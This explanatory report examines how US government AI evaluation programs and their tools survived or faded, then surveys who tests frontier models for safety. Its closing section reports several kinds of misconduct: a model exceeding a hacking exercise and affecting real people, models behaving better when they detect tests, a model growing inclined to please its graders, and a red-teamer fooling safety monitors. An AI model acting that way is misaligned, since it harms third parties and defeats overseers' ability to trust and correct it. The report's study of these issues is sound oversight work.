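JATIC continued only part of XAITK, which had covered many kinds of explanation under DARPA. Kitware's work for JATIC focuses on saliency maps for image models, which Hu, Tunison and colleagues discuss in *Xaitk-Saliency*. The software makes the maps but can't show whether they help an analyst.

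In November 2024 Kitware (2024) announced a second JATIC contract, worth $2.2 million, for XAITK and NRTK. The contract was for one year, so it would have run out around the end of 2025 unless CDAO renewed it.

IBM kept ART as a general toolbox and built a smaller military library on top of it, called HEART (Hardened Extension of ART). According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a short summary of IBM's work, HEART concentrates on military uses such as drones and surveillance. It contains a selection of ART's attacks, connects them to MAITE, and adds guides and a simple app for people who write little code.

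ART can survive the end of any one military contract because it has other users and the Linux Foundation hosts it. But HEART depends on ART, so anyone who installs HEART probably also installs the critical security flaw in ART's latest release.

### How the Pentagon's Armory replaced the original

Two Six Technologies, formerly Two Six Labs, began working on a JATIC version of Armory in 2023, while GARD was still using the original. The company explained its plans to JATIC's leaders in its *Armory open-source strategy*. The JATIC version started as an exact copy of GARD's, but the developers expected the two to "diverge radically". They soon did, and the JATIC version became a library whose parts testers could use separately.

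The company first kept the new version on a closed server because CDAO had not decided how JATIC should handle open-source software. It then proposed releasing the JATIC version publicly as the next version of Armory by the end of 2023. The public copy would be authoritative, and JATIC's server would copy changes from it. This would let JATIC receive outsiders' bug reports while keeping its internal notes private. The company promised the other JATIC contractors a release every quarter.

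The new version got its own name, armory-library, and its own repository. Two Six put a notice on the old repository telling everyone outside GARD to switch, but few people seem to have done so. In mid-2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 183 stars, a kind of public bookmark, for the old repository and 18 for the new one. Switching meant learning a new name and a substantially different program, and many users may have had no reason to switch.

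The quarterly releases ended in June 2024. Three developers kept changing the code until July 2025, making 73 changes in the last year of that work, but they never published a new release. The bug reports are the best evidence of who was using the code. All of them came from five people, at least four of whom worked for Two Six.

The new testbed replaced the original but did not gain a public following. An outsider who wants to repeat a GARD evaluation now has to choose between the original, which its developers no longer support, and a successor with a different design.

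### Who uses JATIC's tools?

Contractors praise JATIC. MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* says the program "significantly enhances the safety, efficiency, and effectiveness of military operations". HEART's documentation calls the library "operation-ready". Neither phrase specifies which office tested which model, or whether the result changed a decision. Kitware more cautiously describes wider adoption across the department as a goal of its second contract.

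Public download counts for armory-library are also inconclusive. They are tiny, which is good evidence that few outsiders use it but weak evidence about use at the Pentagon, because CDAO distributed JATIC's tools through a private server open to people with military, government or certain research center email addresses. A team could use armory-library every day without adding to the public counts.

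There is also little sign that anyone has to use the tools. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a guidance page, asks project managers whether they have chosen suitable metrics and tested their systems thoroughly. It lists JATIC as a resource but does not require its use. The contracts with Kitware and others pay for building the tools but don't oblige a drone program, for example, to run them.

| Product | Latest evidence | Level of survival |
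|---|---|---|
| MAITE | Version 0.9.2, with connections to several JATIC tools | Maintained at least into 2025 |
| XAITK | One-year contract announced in November 2024 | Maintained under that contract, unclear since |
| HEART | Public code and documentation, with no named users | Available |
| Armory-library | No release since June 2024, last code change July 2025 | Available, apparently abandoned |
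| Checkmaite | An app that combines JATIC's tools, now maintained by a company | Maintained |

Checkmaite shows one way the work can continue without JATIC. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite* says the company maintains the app with help from volunteers and has expanded the app's purpose beyond connecting JATIC's tools, although it still handles only image classification and object detection.

CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense and now sits under the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts feared the move would sideline the office's work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said the change had let the office concentrate on delivering AI to users. He was defending his organization, and a focus on delivering AI quickly doesn't necessarily bring more money for testing it.

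### From MediFor to an open contest

DARPA's Media Forensics program (MediFor) began in 2016 and paid 11 teams to build software that detects altered pictures and video. NIST, the separate tester, made the datasets, chose the metrics, wrote the scoring software and ran four yearly evaluations, later called the Media Forensics Challenge. Lee and Yates count 25 teams in the 2018 round, so some outsiders took part.

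DARPA wanted software it could pass on to users, so teams had to deliver their systems in containers. *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) says this requirement "greatly restricted" participation from outside the program. When MediFor ended, NIST opened the challenge to everyone and dropped the requirement. Participants downloaded the test pictures, ran their own software and uploaded the answers.

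The main task was to decide whether a picture had been altered. NIST reused the 2019 test set of about 16,000 pictures, so it could compare the new entries with DARPA's teams. It scored them by AUC, the ranking measure that TrojAI also used:

| System | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best DARPA-funded system in 2019 | 0.87 |
| One DARPA-funded team in 2019 | 0.81 |
| The same team after training on the test set | 0.99 |
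| Best entry from outside the program | 0.62 |
| Guessing | 0.50 |

After the 2019 evaluation, NIST released the correct answers. One team trained its system on them, and its score on the same pictures rose from 0.81 to 0.99. Guan and colleagues attribute part of the gain to larger and better training data, but acknowledge that systems can do very well on pictures they were trained on. The 0.99 is therefore almost no evidence of how the system would handle a new picture. It still tops the public leaderboard, with no note beside it on how the team got it.

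The open challenge also gave teams many chances to tune their systems, because each team could enter up to ten per task and submit each one as often as it liked. NIST's face recognition tests are far stricter.

Simpler entry attracted few competitors. By 2021 NIST had sent MediFor data to more than 500 people in 26 countries, and 59 participants had registered for the open challenge. Yet five of the nine leaderboards on NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* page are empty. Guan and colleagues found that outside researchers lacked time, money and suitable training data, and NIST offered no funding.

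The last entries date from June 2024, and the page now carries a notice that the evaluation has finished. NIST still lists the datasets for registered users and links to its scoring software. Researchers also still use some of the data. In June 2026 the benchmark tracker Wizwand listed a new score on "NIST 16", the usual name for a set of pictures that MediFor released when it began. That set is older than today's image generators, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a detector can catch current fakes.

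### From SemaFor to a private tester

DARPA's second media forensics program, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to September 2024. Its teams worked on detecting fakes, tracing them to a source and judging whether someone had made them for a malicious purpose. Only teams in the program could join its evaluations.

Six months before the program ended, DARPA launched a public catalog of the program's open-source tools and a series of small open contests, called AI FORCE, to keep the work going (DARPA, 2024). The contests covered tasks such as detecting synthetic speech and tracing fake videos of people talking.

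DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) reports that DARPA handed AI FORCE to the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) in March 2025. DSRI belongs to UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, the safety organization that TrojAI's manager had named as a model for certifying AI. DSRI agreed to run the contests, announce the results and award research grants. DARPA and DSRI signed a cooperative research and development agreement. Under such an agreement, a federal agency can contribute staff and equipment but no money, so DSRI presumably needed other funding.

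The contests that DSRI has since helped run are called SAFE. They brought back a feature that NIST's open challenge had given up, because teams submit software and never see the test material. The first one dealt with synthetic speech. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, describe how it worked:

1. The organizers collected real speech from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls and old radio recordings, and made fake speech with 13 generators.
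2. They set the difficulty of the first task using two detectors from SemaFor, so that both scored 0.83.
3. Teams uploaded their detectors to the Hugging Face website, up to five times a day. The organizers ran every detector on the same type of computer with no internet connection.
4. During the contest, teams saw scores for only 10 of the real sources and 7 of the generators. The final ranking used them all.

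The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fake clips caught and the share of real clips correctly passed. Twelve teams sent more than 700 submissions in the first round. The best team, from the Politecnico di Milano, got these results:

| Fake speech | Fakes caught | Real clips passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Compressed or otherwise processed | 67% | 93% | 0.80 |
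| Disguised with car noise, echo or re-recording | 39% | 92% | 0.66 |

The best detector missed about six in ten fakes when they were disguised in ways that take no special skill, such as playing them through a loudspeaker and recording them again, or adding the sound of a car.

The final ranking was a weaker safeguard than a true holdout set because it included material that teams had already received scores on. For unaltered speech, the winner's balanced accuracy averaged about 0.91 on the generators it had feedback on and 0.82 on the withheld ones. Tuning may explain some of that gap, but the withheld generators may also have been harder. All five leading teams struggled with one of them, Zonos.

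A video contest followed in 2025, with 6,000 clips and a limit of three submissions a day. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the leading detectors did well on unaltered fakes, including some from generators the teams had received no feedback on, but got worse after ordinary changes such as resizing and compression. The organizers also used a language model to generate explanations of software crashes from the error logs, whereas teams in TrojAI had to work out the causes themselves.

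DSRI then ran a contest on edited images, in which teams uploaded containers to the institute's own testing platform. Politecnico di Milano announced in March 2026 that a team from the university had won all the tasks (*ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge*, 2026).

JATIC paid the developers of DARPA's software to keep working on it, and DSRI continued the contests with new test material. DSRI's approach is better suited to detecting fakes, because a detector that caught fakes from last year's generators may miss those from this year's. It also costs more to sustain, because each contest needs new recordings, new fakes and someone to run the submissions.

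## Why did some methods last and others not?

Almost all of these programs left something that people used after the funding ended, but it was rarely the whole test. The table shows what remained, graded by the levels from the first section. "Used" means "used for new results", and where the latest evidence is old, its year is given.

| Program | Data | Software | Metrics | Test organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
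| Early speech and message tests | Available | Available | Used | Message conferences ended in 1998 |
| TREC | Used | Used | Used | Running |
| Face recognition tests | Used, still hidden | Used | Used | Running |
| Intrusion detection | Used (2015) | Unclear | Used | Ended in 1999 |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Used (2020) | Port runs on Linux | Formula available | Ended in 2016 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Used | Parts of the winner used | Patch test used, points formula available | Contest ended in 2025, OpenSSF hosts a successor suite |
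| Explainable AI | No common dataset | Part of the toolkit maintained (2025) | Satisfaction scale used | Ended in 2021 |
| GARD | APRICOT used (2021) | ART maintained, Armory available | Available | Ended, Pentagon took over some tools |
| TrojAI | Used (2025) | Test harness available | ROC-AUC used, Fidelity available | Ended in 2024 |
| MediFor and SemaFor | Used | Available | Used | NIST's contest ended, DSRI's ran in 2026 |

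Metrics did best, but the programs deserve only part of the credit. ROC-AUC comes from a method that radar engineers used in the Second World War, and it would have survived without TrojAI. Test organizations did worst. Almost nothing reached the top level, a test that someone has to use. The clearest example at that level is the Cyber Grand Challenge's format, which was compulsory at DEF CON for one weekend.

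### A host with its own budget

TREC best shows the value of a permanent host, because NIST kept it going after DARPA stopped paying for it. Datasets benefit from a host too. The Linguistic Data Consortium was founded in 1992 because language researchers had too little data they could share (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, 2022). The consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania, charges for membership, so its archive doesn't depend on any one program.

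But NIST has also stopped many tests. NIST's *Past Projects* lists its work for two DARPA translation programs, GALE and TRANSTAC. For GALE, NIST counted the edits needed to make a machine translation fluent and accurate. TRANSTAC, which ran from 2006 to 2010, developed speech translators for soldiers. NIST's hidden tests for TrojAI and its open media forensics contest have also ended.

The tests that survived probably did so because someone outside NIST wanted the results. Intelligence agencies wanted better search engines, and the Department of Homeland Security uses face recognition at the border. NIST's permanence doesn't explain why only some tests lasted, because NIST was just as permanent in all these cases.

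### A format that outsiders already used

The AI Cyber Challenge's tasks were easy to reuse because they were in the OSS-Fuzz format. The earlier contest's programs ran on DECREE, so Trail of Bits had to port them first. The KDD Cup table of intrusion data also worked with software that students already had.

A familiar format makes a test easier to try, but people also need a reason to try it. Researchers adopted TREC's first collection, though it was far larger than anything they were used to, because they had long wanted one like it. Armory faded even though it ran its attacks through ART, which had plenty of users.

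### Hidden data that someone renews

NIST's face tests and DSRI's SAFE contests fit this explanation, since both keep their material secret and add to it. The intrusion data does not fit, because it stayed in use for well over a decade although nobody renewed it. TrojAI's testers made new models for 27 rounds, but the testing stopped when the program did.

Renewal adds a recurring bill, which makes a test more likely to end when its sponsor leaves.

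Some ways of renewing data can also backfire. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for examples that the current model gets wrong, train a new model, and repeat. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds. TREC is less exposed to this problem because NIST doesn't choose new queries to defeat last year's winner.

### Low running costs

Low cost alone does not seem to explain why some methods lasted. Word error rate and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale cost almost nothing to maintain, and people still use both. But people also still use TREC, which cost about $1.5 million a year up to 2009. The explainable AI program's eight-part checklist for judging studies was cheap to reuse, yet it does not seem to have spread.

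### A score simple enough to compare

DARPA's early speech recognition contests used a crude measure, the number of words each system got right, but they settled an argument that years of debate had not. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on interviews and archives, describes how the first contest, in 1987, compared a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon with a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical system got slightly more words right. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won clearly.

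Yet the satisfaction scale spread without giving comparable scores, and NIST's open media forensics contest had a simple score but attracted few entries.

None of the five explanations works alone. The cases fit better if methods can last in two ways. A formula, questionnaire or file lasts when many people find it convenient to copy, whether or not it is good. An expensive test lasts when an organization needs new results for its own purposes. Research software, such as Armory and TrojAI's test harness, often falls in between because it needs regular repairs and nobody's job depends on making them. ART has done better because developers use it on their own models.

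### Was the separate tester the reason?

Every program in the table had some kind of separate tester, so having one can't explain why TREC lasted and Armory did not. Benchmarks that lasted without a government tester are a more useful comparison.

Some of the methods that lasted began as side projects. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, credits David Aha with creating the UCI repository, a free online collection of datasets, as a graduate student. Aha later led the evaluation in DARPA's explainable AI program. NIST, a government agency, supplied the original data for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but others made it last. Bell Labs researchers improved the NIST dataset in 1993, according to Koch and Peterson, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that a public leaderboard still tracks results on MNIST.

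A university group led by Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, a collection of photos, and paid online workers to label them. The main version has about 1.3 million training pictures. Academics ran an annual contest on it from 2010 to 2017 and kept the test answers secret, so ImageNet had a separate tester in those years, though not a government one. But researchers mostly reported results on another set of pictures, whose answers anyone could download. By the time the contest ended, so much software supported ImageNet, and its users maintained that software for their own work, that its builders had little left to do.

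RobustBench is a closer comparison with GARD because it also ranks defenses against altered pictures. Academic researchers started it in 2020, during GARD's first year. It measures a model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no manual adjustment. It uses pictures from public test sets such as CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes. Developers submit their models, and anyone can download many of them. The leaderboard added defenses from 2024, after Armory's last release.

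RobustBench takes few resources to run because it uses fixed attacks and public data, but its standard test leaves out adaptive attacks. The organizers reduce this problem by restricting which kinds of defense can enter and by listing a lower score when someone finds a stronger attack.

Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) points out that, according to textbook statistics, public tests like these should have quickly become unreliable. The theory called for strictly limiting access to the test set, but researchers put it on the internet. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, many after numerous unreported trials.

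In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, equivalent to losing about five years of progress. But models that had done better on the old pictures generally did better on the new ones too. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and that overfitting to the public test was not the main cause of the drop.

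Hardt adds that models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The order even held when researchers trained each type of model from scratch on ImageNot, a set of messy web pictures they had made as different from ImageNet as possible.

A correct ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing between two designs. A border agency also needs to know how often a face scanner will fail on its own travelers, which a ranking doesn't show. A separate tester can help by using realistic pictures, some of which the agency may have to supply. Keeping the test data secret matters most when teams could otherwise train on it, as one team did in media forensics.

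A separate tester was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to last. It helped get speech research funded. It also helped when the tester was a permanent organization that could take over the test, as NIST did with TREC. But Lincoln Laboratory was a separate tester too, and its most widely used product was the flawed intrusion data.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table has only ten rows, and five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations never occur in it. The rows also overlap, since NIST was a tester in five of them. The programs have not had equal time to fail. TREC has lasted more than three decades, while the AI Cyber Challenge ended only in 2025.

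The famous survivors are also easier to study than the failures. GALE and TRANSTAC each get a few lines on a NIST page, while TREC has its own economic study. A list of every finished DARPA program would probably show a much lower survival rate. But private use can hide survivors, because a tool that the Pentagon runs on a closed network may look abandoned from outside.

The people who ran the programs wrote much of their history. Wayne described his own programs, and TrojAI's testers and managers wrote its final report. The origin of the common task is uncertain. Church credits Wayne, but Koch and Peterson write that another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed the system in 1985 and that Wayne saw its potential and organized the first contest.

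### Did common tasks produce steady progress?

In a 2011 abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes testing by separate teams as a precaution against fraud that turned out to be a very effective way for researchers to communicate. He suggests that its most important effects may be letting more people enter a field and spreading results faster.

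Liberman also observed that error rates tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they level off. If a system gets 40% of words wrong and that rate falls by a tenth each year, it will get about 14% wrong after ten years. Few of those yearly gains would impress anyone in a demonstration, but a shared test can detect them.

Church agrees that the method worked. He recounts Liberman's observation that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. That suggests much of the benefit came from the data and the scoring rules, which researchers could use without the official tester. But Church worries that publication now depends on better numbers and that papers offer less and less insight.

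The statistician David Donoho argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used common tasks systematically.

The problem with Donoho's argument is that nobody assigned common tasks to fields at random. DARPA chose problems such as speech recognition, which had fairly clear right answers and obvious buyers, and these might have progressed quickly anyway. Research on them also got money, data and faster computers at the same time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that DARPA had the authority and resources to make the method the norm, so its spread doesn't prove it was the best method available. The explainable AI program dropped its common test, and the field still had no agreed standard four years later. This gives Donoho some support, but explanations are also harder to score than transcripts.

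### A few datasets from a few institutions

Critics of benchmarks have better numbers. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 133 research areas using Papers With Code, a public catalog of papers and datasets. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

Gini = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use)

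The Gini coefficient is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose an area has four datasets, and papers use one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. Of the six possible pairs, three differ by 60 and three by 0, so the average difference is 30. The average use is 25. The Gini coefficient is the average difference divided by twice the average use, which is 30 / 50, or 0.60.

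That was also the median for real research areas in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, with a smaller increase in language research. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses. In more than half of the areas, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data made for a different task.

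Government money is part of this pattern. By the researchers' count, four of the eight leading face recognition datasets were funded entirely by companies, the U.S. military or the Chinese government. One of the four, IJB-A, came from an IARPA program.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) used the same catalog and found that the top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. Among datasets with first results in 2018, those shares were 22% and 21%. Some of the concentration may therefore reflect age, because older datasets have had more time to appear in papers.

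Koch and colleagues themselves give a good reason not to treat all concentration as harmful. Researchers need to work on the same benchmark for a while to find out whether it measures anything useful, and many groups can't afford to build a large dataset or can't get access to the necessary records. If rankings carry over from one dataset to another, a field may also need fewer datasets than it seems to.

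But a stable ranking doesn't make a dataset fair or lawful to use. Two of the eight face datasets had been withdrawn by 2021, one over serious ethical violations.

### Did benchmarks make research narrower?

Koch and Peterson go further and argue that benchmarks helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger neural networks. When publication depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to improve the current winner slightly. Methods that are easier to explain, or that need less data and electricity, get no credit for those advantages. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* develops the same argument and adds that the growth of neural networks and the reliance on benchmarks reinforced each other. Large neural networks did best on accuracy, and because nobody could easily see how they worked, researchers had to rely even more on benchmarks to judge them.

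Koch and Peterson accept that this brought very rapid progress and that graphics chips, large datasets and company money also mattered. The best counterargument comes from their own history, in which benchmarks coexisted with a wide range of methods, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines, for about 25 years after DARPA's first contest. The field narrowed only after 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Benchmarks may have made the winner obvious, but it won because of the chips and data. Research on the older methods also stayed roughly level as the field grew, so it lost share without being abandoned.

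Koch and Peterson also describe power moving from government to large companies. Church, who used to direct language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told them that "NIST no longer matters." That may be fair for the research they studied, but not for face recognition, where companies still send NIST their software.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that ideas should matter more than scores, takes up the monoculture criticism and adds that the choice of test set often decides which model wins. That seems to contradict Hardt, who accepts the main criticisms of benchmarks but finds that rankings are stable. Both can be right, because a large difference between two designs may hold up on any reasonable test set, while a gain of half a point may disappear when someone retrains the same model from a different random start.

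Hardt also limits his defense to benchmarks with a single task. Many language model benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order of the best ones. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weaker models join and come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average worsens to 2. B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead.

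## Who tests frontier AI models for safety now, and on what terms?

Developers, government institutes and a few private organizations now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer usually decides how much outside testers can see. NIST has more control in its face recognition tests, where a company gets a score only if it hands over its software.

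### What the tests measure

Safety tests of frontier models cover dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies and safeguards. To test abilities, testers check what a model could do if someone wanted it to cause harm, such as attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon. They often switch off the model's safeguards for this, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. To test tendencies, they check whether the model deceives people or does things nobody approved. To test safeguards, they check whether filters and monitors would stop the model from causing harm.

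A test meant to measure a model's ability can also produce evidence of a harmful tendency, as one did in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off, to measure its ability. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

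Tendencies are hard to measure because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Newer models behaved better in the same exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved or the newer models had detected the test. Both explanations fit the test scores, but only the first gives reason to expect better behavior outside tests.

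A researcher from the nonprofit METR spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its safeguards by playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) says the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

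### The same model at 70% and 100%

A model's score for an ability also depends on the test harness, which includes the instructions, the tools and how the model keeps track of its work. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, shows how large the effect can be, though it is not a safety test. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

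Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra therefore scored almost nine points lower than Fable with that setup, although its adapted score is 21 points higher than Fable's.

The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but the adapted score is more relevant for a dangerous ability, because an attacker would also look for the setup that works best. A tester who used only the standard setup would have underestimated Astra by almost 30 points.

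American defense and intelligence agencies want a harness that they can reuse. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* describes their 2026 request, called MYSTIC DEPOT, which gave companies until March 24 to respond. Besides running on closed networks and testing new models automatically, the harness should:

- test any vendor's model against the government's own criteria
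- attack models with hostile prompts and simulate bad network connections
- let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together

The agencies plan to use it in many programs and also want new benchmarks. Bidders have to explain how they would maintain the benchmarks and keep vendors from gaming them. Requiring a maintenance plan is an improvement on DARPA's GARD schedule, which had no maintenance after its last month, but it does not by itself fund the work.

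### The developers' own tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves, and they can see far more than anyone else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company argues from its tests. One of its three main subjects is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

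A company has an interest in finding that its own product is safe, but its internal tests sometimes lead it to pause work. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August 2026 after its own tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI takes some of its results seriously, but it doesn't help outsiders judge the tests that led to no pause.

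### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It first got access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. It didn't need an agreement to test the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, because anyone can download them.

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on cooperation from developers. It publishes its test harness, Inspect, as open-source software. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer. Other organizations can use the institute's methods without seeing the tests it keeps private. METR's open-source platform, Hawk, runs tests written for Inspect.

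Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, it can require a provider to give it access to a model and can appoint outside experts to examine the model.

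### METR and Apollo Research

METR tests whether AI agents can do long tasks on their own and whether they could escape human control. It takes no payment from developers for this work, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR relies on donors, and for 2026 it sought about $5 million for each area of its work (METR, 2025).

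METR depends heavily on AI companies to evaluate their models. Of the 15 reports on its list of model evaluations, 12 came from partnerships with a developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could download. Testers are thus most independent when they study open models, but the strongest models are closed.

METR has also tried assessing companies instead of single models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR looked at what harm an AI agent inside each company could do, why it might try and whether anyone would stop it. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish,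 but METR says they withheld nothing else that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Apollo Research, based in London, studies whether models deceive the people supervising them, and it too works closely with developers. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Apollo and OpenAI compared versions of the model o3 from different stages of training and found that later ones were more inclined to please whoever graded them. An outsider could not have done this alone, because OpenAI had not released those versions. But the study was not an independent test, since OpenAI helped carry it out.

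The table applies the first section's four questions about independence to each tester.

| Tester | Who pays? | Who holds the test material? | Who runs the tests? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The developer | The developer or a partner it hires | The developer | The developer |
| CAISI | US government | CAISI | CAISI | CAISI, within its agreements with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | The institute | The institute | The institute, within its agreements with developers |
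| METR | Donors, with free model use from developers | METR has its own tasks, developers hold the internal evidence | METR | METR, but developers can withhold private evidence |
| Apollo Research | Grants, at least in its early years | Apollo | Apollo, sometimes with the developer | Apollo, and developers in their own reports |
| European Commission | The EU | The Commission | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission, subject to trade secrets |

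### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report. METR had been able to go into more depth a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it also had other internal material and Anthropic's staff answered its questions.

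In October, the reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The finding therefore offers little reassurance about the next, more capable model.

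The reviewers saw examples in the internal version of Anthropic's report that the public version left out. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say the company cut nothing, and that its comments led to small changes but did not affect their conclusions.

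The terms of testing were already changing. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment and workspace in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions but could still require them to remove sensitive details.

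Anthropic made heavy use of its right to cut material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report, published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were cuts, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

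In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The October reviewers could publish all of their review, but they saw little. The November team's conclusions are probably better informed because it saw much more, but readers have to take more of them on trust because the team had to leave out its best evidence.

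### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to turn down an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

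METR's record is a partial answer to the first point. Before the October review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Personal ties evidently don't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public, though they might still soften what it says. The record does not answer the last point, because Anthropic invited METR in and no law obliges the company to let METR stay.

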